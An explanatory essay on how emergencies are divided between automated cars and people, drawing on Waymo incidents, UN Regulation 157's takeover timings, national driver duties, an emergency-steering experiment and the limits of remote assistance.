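We can learn little about the abilities of Waymo's cars from two serious crashes in the autumn of 2026. In Los Angeles in September, a speeding SUV crossed three lanes in the wrong direction and hit a slowing Waymo car head-on, according to Waymo's report, which is reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In Phoenix on 16 November, a speeding driver hit a Waymo car that had stopped at a junction and pushed it into a second Waymo car. Three people went to hospital,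 according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. An attentive person might have avoided the Los Angeles crash, but a driver waiting in a queue of traffic, as in Phoenix, usually has nowhere to go.

A federal inquiry into how Waymo's cars respond to school buses is more revealing. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta, and the company updated its software in late 2025 to fix this. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Most of the reported incidents happened after the company finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened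 a recall query*. Waymo had reported no collisions in its earlier recall filing.

These incidents would hardly appear in crash statistics because nobody was hurt, but a car that passes a stopped school bus may cause an emergency.

### Fast reactions and good judgement

The evidence in favour of automated cars is strongest on reaction speed. Emergency braking studies and reconstructions cover situations where the danger has already appeared and the outcome depends mostly on how soon and how hard the car brakes. If the system recognises a stationary vehicle in its lane, it will probably do better than a person who has just looked up.

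Judgement in unfamiliar situations is harder to test. Engineers can simulate only the scenarios they have thought of or already met, and crash data include too few examples of any one strange event. The known failures of automated cars don't show that people judge better overall. When a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026, five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to Land Line. To compare judgement fairly, researchers would need to know how often people and automated cars make such mistakes in similar situations.

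Faster reflexes would not have prevented the mistake in Austin or the dragging in San Francisco, because both cars had already stopped. In both cases a person had time to check the situation, but in Austin a remote assistant did check and wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off.

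## Can emergencies be divided between the person and the car?

A car can usually wait for a person to look around once it has stopped, but not two seconds before a crash. This suggests a compromise in which the car handles whatever has to happen within a few seconds, and a person handles whatever the car can announce in time or leave until it has stopped.

The compromise divides emergencies by how much time they allow, not by how hard they are, so the car keeps control in a sudden emergency even if it is likely to handle it badly. Bainbridge recommended a similar division for industrial plants, and the German Ethics Commission recommended one for cars.

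### What UN Regulation 157 requires

United Nations Regulation No. 157, on Level 3 lane-keeping systems, sets out this division in detail. It applies at speeds up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

If a collision is imminent, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre by itself, braking as hard as the car can if necessary. It may also swerve, but it may leave its lane only if its sensors cover enough of the road to the front, side and rear, and swerving is at least as safe as braking. The system then continues to drive. In the motorway case, the woman does not need to do anything. The regulation requires only a visual signal to tell her about the manoeuvre, so she will probably learn of it from the braking.

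The takeover request is for situations that leave more time. The system must continuously check that the driver is available to respond. It must have detected at least two kinds of signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning has no effect within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. It also issues one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

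Here is what follows a request if nobody responds and the car is travelling at 100 km/h.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and stops any film or game on its own screens |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, with vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre and turns on its hazard lights |
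| About 17 s | Comes to a stop, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared |

For a planned event such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before reaching it, even if the driver never responds. At a steady 100 km/h, the car covers 278 metres in ten seconds and another 96 while braking, so it must issue the request at least 374 metres ahead. At 130 km/h, the distance is 524 metres.

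For an unplanned event, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may not leave ten seconds. Suppose it detects a fallen load 300 metres ahead while travelling at 100 km/h. After ten seconds at that speed, it would be only 22 metres away. However, the system must keep driving while it waits for a response, and it may stop if something blocks the way. The main exception is a severe fault, which may leave the system unable to drive properly. In that case, it may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre at once.

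The regulation also addresses a problem found in the takeover experiments: people can grab the wheel before they understand the scene. If the driver merely takes hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that she is attentive before it switches off, for example by checking that she is looking at the road or the mirrors. Looking at the road doesn't guarantee that she understands the scene, but it is a better sign than a hand on the wheel. Automatic emergency braking must also stay on after the handover.

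### The competent and careful driver

Where the regulation gives no specific test, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. An annex offers two models of this driver as guidance. The simpler one can only brake. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds to build up to full braking of about 7.6 metres per second squared. Because the braking builds up gradually, the last step costs about as much distance as another 0.3 seconds of delay. The distance the model driver needs to stop is therefore roughly

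d = v (0.4 + 0.75 + 0.3) + v² / (2 × 7.6)

where v is the speed in metres per second. At 100 km/h this comes to 91 metres, or 3.3 seconds of travel. The woman's car has 56 metres. If the clock starts when the broken-down car comes into view, the model driver hits it at more than 80 km/h.

The regulation uses such models to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones, and the motorway crash would count as unpreventable by this calculation. The annex's examples only go up to 60 km/h, so applying the model here is an extrapolation. A manufacturer also couldn't rely on the model alone to excuse the crash. Another clause requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another, and under the annex, systems should prevent some crashes that a person couldn't.

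The regulation is more exact about cars that cut in. The system must avoid a slower car that moves into its lane and holds its speed if

TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where TTC is the time left before a collision, in seconds, and v is the difference between the two speeds. The first term is the time to collision that a car needs if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for a short delay. At a speed difference of 50 km/h, the limit is about 1.5 seconds. The clock starts when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the line, and its sideways movement must already have been visible for 0.72 seconds.

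This benchmark is a person who is already driving and paying attention. A system could fall somewhat short of that standard and still do much better than the woman would if it handed control to her.

### What German and British law ask of the person

The regulation governs how manufacturers build the car, and national law sets the driver's duties. Under section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, a driver may turn away from the traffic while an automated system is driving. She must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay if the system prompts her to, or if she recognises, or obvious circumstances should make her recognise, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

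British law gives the person less to do. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, concluded in 2022 that a system is not self-driving if it needs a person to monitor the road. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which adopts this test, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The person in the driving seat must be fit to drive and must respond to a takeover request. She is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives until the time allowed for responding runs out. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027. International standards will probably shape its technical requirements, according to *UN automated driving regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Shoosmiths.

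The two laws would treat the woman the same way in the original case, since neither requires her to notice a broken-down car while she reads. They could differ if thick fog came down and the system failed to react to it. A German court might hold that the fog was obvious and that she should have taken over without a request. In Britain the fault would lie with the system. The German rule gives some protection against errors the car doesn't detect, but only when they are obvious to someone who isn't watching. It also makes it harder for her to know when she has done enough.

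### The rules in 2026

Regulation 157 covers only motorways and similar roads. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted broader rules for automated driving systems, including those of robotaxis. It held two votes because the countries belong to two different agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the older agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the newer agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. For the United States, adoption only starts a process in which each country decides how much of the text to put into its own law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

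The new rules keep human fallback as an option. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by AUTOCRYPT, which sells car security software, describes two classes of system. One relies on a "fallback user" who must take over on request, and the other does not need one. The first must check that the user is ready before it hands over control, and must bring the car to a safe state if the user does not respond.

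They also keep the competent and careful driver as the benchmark. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected that the draft's comparison with an imaginary driver is not enough unless regulators can measure it. The objection seems right. Regulation 157 can define its driver with a few reaction times because motorway conflicts are fairly simple. A robotaxi also encounters children near schools and police officers directing traffic, and reaction times can't be used to work out how slowly a careful person would drive past a queue of parents' cars.

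China's ministry of industry is preparing mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4 that build on the UN rules and require better user training, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). By late June the drafting was complete and the standard was awaiting approval (王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*). The ministry had allowed the first two Level 3 models onto selected roads in Beijing and Chongqing in December 2025.

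Most Chinese drivers who use automation will still have to supervise it for some time. Zhang (2026) reports in *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role* that cars with Level 2 systems made up 70 per cent of new passenger car sales in China in 2026. The draft Level 2 standards that followed the Xiaomi crash therefore affect far more people than the Level 3 rules do. Europe is also about to rely more on drivers to supervise automation. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that let Level 2 systems do things the earlier rules had restricted. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European road safety group ETSC calls the resulting technology risky. The compromise does not apply at Level 2, because the driver remains responsible for both sudden and slow emergencies.

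### When an override helps and when it causes the crash

Even where the car is responsible for sudden emergencies, the driver may try to intervene. According to the introduction to Regulation 157, she can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules limit this. Her steering overrides the system only above a certain force and duration, and the threshold depends partly on whether she is attentive. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the danger has passed. If it detects that her steering or pedal input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or ignore that input.

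*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) tested how much control drivers should keep. 48 people aged 20 to 30 steered a simulated car at a constant 60 km/h. Pedestrians, deer or vehicles entered the lane about one second ahead, and an automatic system then steered around them.

For a third of the drivers, the system disconnected the steering wheel during the manoeuvre, so turning it had no effect on the car. For the other two groups, the wheel stayed connected while a motor turned it. The motor was about three times as stiff in one group as in the other, which made it harder to resist. The system worked correctly eight times for each driver and then failed without warning. For half of the drivers, it did nothing to avoid an obstacle, and for the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic when there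 was no obstacle.

| Driver's connection to the wheel | Crashes when the system worked | Crashes when it did nothing | Crashes when it steered into traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Connected, stiff motor | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Connected, weak motor | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Drivers who could easily overrule the system spoiled almost a quarter of its correct manoeuvres, but prevented most of the crashes it would have caused by steering into traffic. The differences in the middle column could be due to chance.

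Which arrangement is best depends on how often the system steers when it shouldn't. Let q be the share of its manoeuvres that are false. With the driver disconnected, every false manoeuvre ended in a crash and no correct one did, so the crash rate is q. With the weak motor, it is 0.23(1 − q) + 0.38q. The two rates are equal when q is about 0.27, and disconnecting the driver leads to fewer crashes when q is lower. Some of these figures come from only eight drivers, so the true threshold could be quite different.

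Keeping false alarms below a quarter of all emergency manoeuvres is harder than it may sound. Real emergencies are rare, so even a few false alarms make up a large share of the total. If a car has to swerve for a real obstacle once every 100,000 kilometres, one false swerve every 300,000 kilometres is enough to reach a quarter.

The experiment probably makes overrides look more useful than they would be to a standby driver. The participants were steering for themselves until each obstacle appeared, and the experimenters had told them to expect obstacles and keep their hands on the wheel. The woman on the motorway would have neither advantage. However, the participants could not control their speed. A driver who can brake has a safer way to intervene, because braking harder than the system rarely puts the car into someone else's path.

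An override is most likely to help when the driver has noticed something the car hasn't and has had time to make sure of it. If she feels a wheel wobbling or sees that the car is following old lane markings towards a barrier, she should take over. An override is most likely to cause a crash when she is reacting to the car's manoeuvre, for example by pulling the wheel back because the car has suddenly swerved. But the steering motor may detect the same force in both cases.

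*When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle* (Narayanan, 2019) proposes that a car should use fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, to judge whether taking control from a driver is morally justified. This could balance respect for the driver's choice against the danger. But the car would still have to judge the danger with its own sensors. If it has wrongly detected an obstacle, it may treat the driver's correction as dangerous and suppress it. Regulation 157's permission to ignore dangerous inputs has the same problem, because it works well when a driver panics but can also block a driver who is right.

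### Helpers who are not in the car

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so remote helpers deal with the problems that can wait. They usually advise the car rather than drive it. A helper may plot a route around an obstacle or confirm one the car has suggested, according to the National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle safety reforms*, an Australian consultation. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles prohibit remote operators from driving them (DGITM (2024), a French transport ministry document).

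The drafters of the new UN rules took a similar approach, according to guidance summarised in *ADS guidance and interpretation* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The same document describes another proposal, for following police instructions. A car with a fallback user could hand over to that person, while any manufacturer could use remote help or let the officer drive.

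Cruise said in 2023 that its remote helpers answered nearly all requests within three seconds. That doesn't include the time a helper needs to look at the scene, and three seconds is already longer than the woman on the motorway has. Remote help therefore suits the second kind of case, where the car has stopped or can safely slow down.

It also depends on how many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation that a backlog built up, and cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

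An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 helpers can each handle one request a minute, and the fleet normally makes 10 requests a minute, so half of the helpers' time is free. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 30 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait 15 minutes.

A company could hire more helpers, but it would have to pay them to sit idle on most days. A standby driver in every car would avoid the queue, which is a real advantage of human fallback on board, but only for slow problems. Nobody without a licence could then travel alone. Waymo instead decided to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That reduces the queue by returning some decisions to the car, including some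 that the company had thought a person should check.

### Errors the car doesn't notice

Emergencies can be divided between the person and the car only if the car detects that it has a problem. Regulation 157 requires the system to detect every situation in which it must return control to the driver, but no regulation can guarantee that it will. Uber's car in Tempe, for example, did not detect the danger until about a second before the crash.

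Manufacturers can build in a second system that looks for danger independently, instead of relying on a supervising driver to catch such errors. The Volvo's own emergency brake would have done this if Uber had left it on. The new UN rules require companies to monitor their cars in service and report serious incidents, which helps correct errors after they have harmed or nearly harmed someone. Consumer Reports wants American reports to show whether the car had signaled for a person to intervene and whether a remote helper was involved. With those details, investigators could count how often cars failed without signaling for help.

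### Places where stopping is dangerous

The division also assumes that a car can make itself safe by stopping. This is usually true on a quiet street, but on a motorway the car may stop in a live lane and become an obstacle that another driver sees only two seconds ahead. The broken-down car in the woman's lane could be an automated car whose driver never responded.

Regulation 157 reduces this risk. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during its minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it can reach a hard shoulder or another safer place. If it can't get there because of traffic or a fault, it stops in its lane with its hazard lights on. But a tunnel or a bridge may have no hard shoulder, and a car that stops in the smoke of a wildfire may put its passengers in more danger than if it had driven on.

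The newer rules state when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition" but not how or where, according to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Stopping in lane and driving to the nearest parking space are both possible examples. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) argued in April that every system should at least aim for a safe location, whether or not it has a fallback user. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a separate comment on the draft, noted that manufacturers would not have to report a car that had stopped in an unsafe place, and that the draft did not define an unsafe place. Unless national regulators ask for these reports, they may learn of a bad stopping place only after another vehicle has hit the stationary car.
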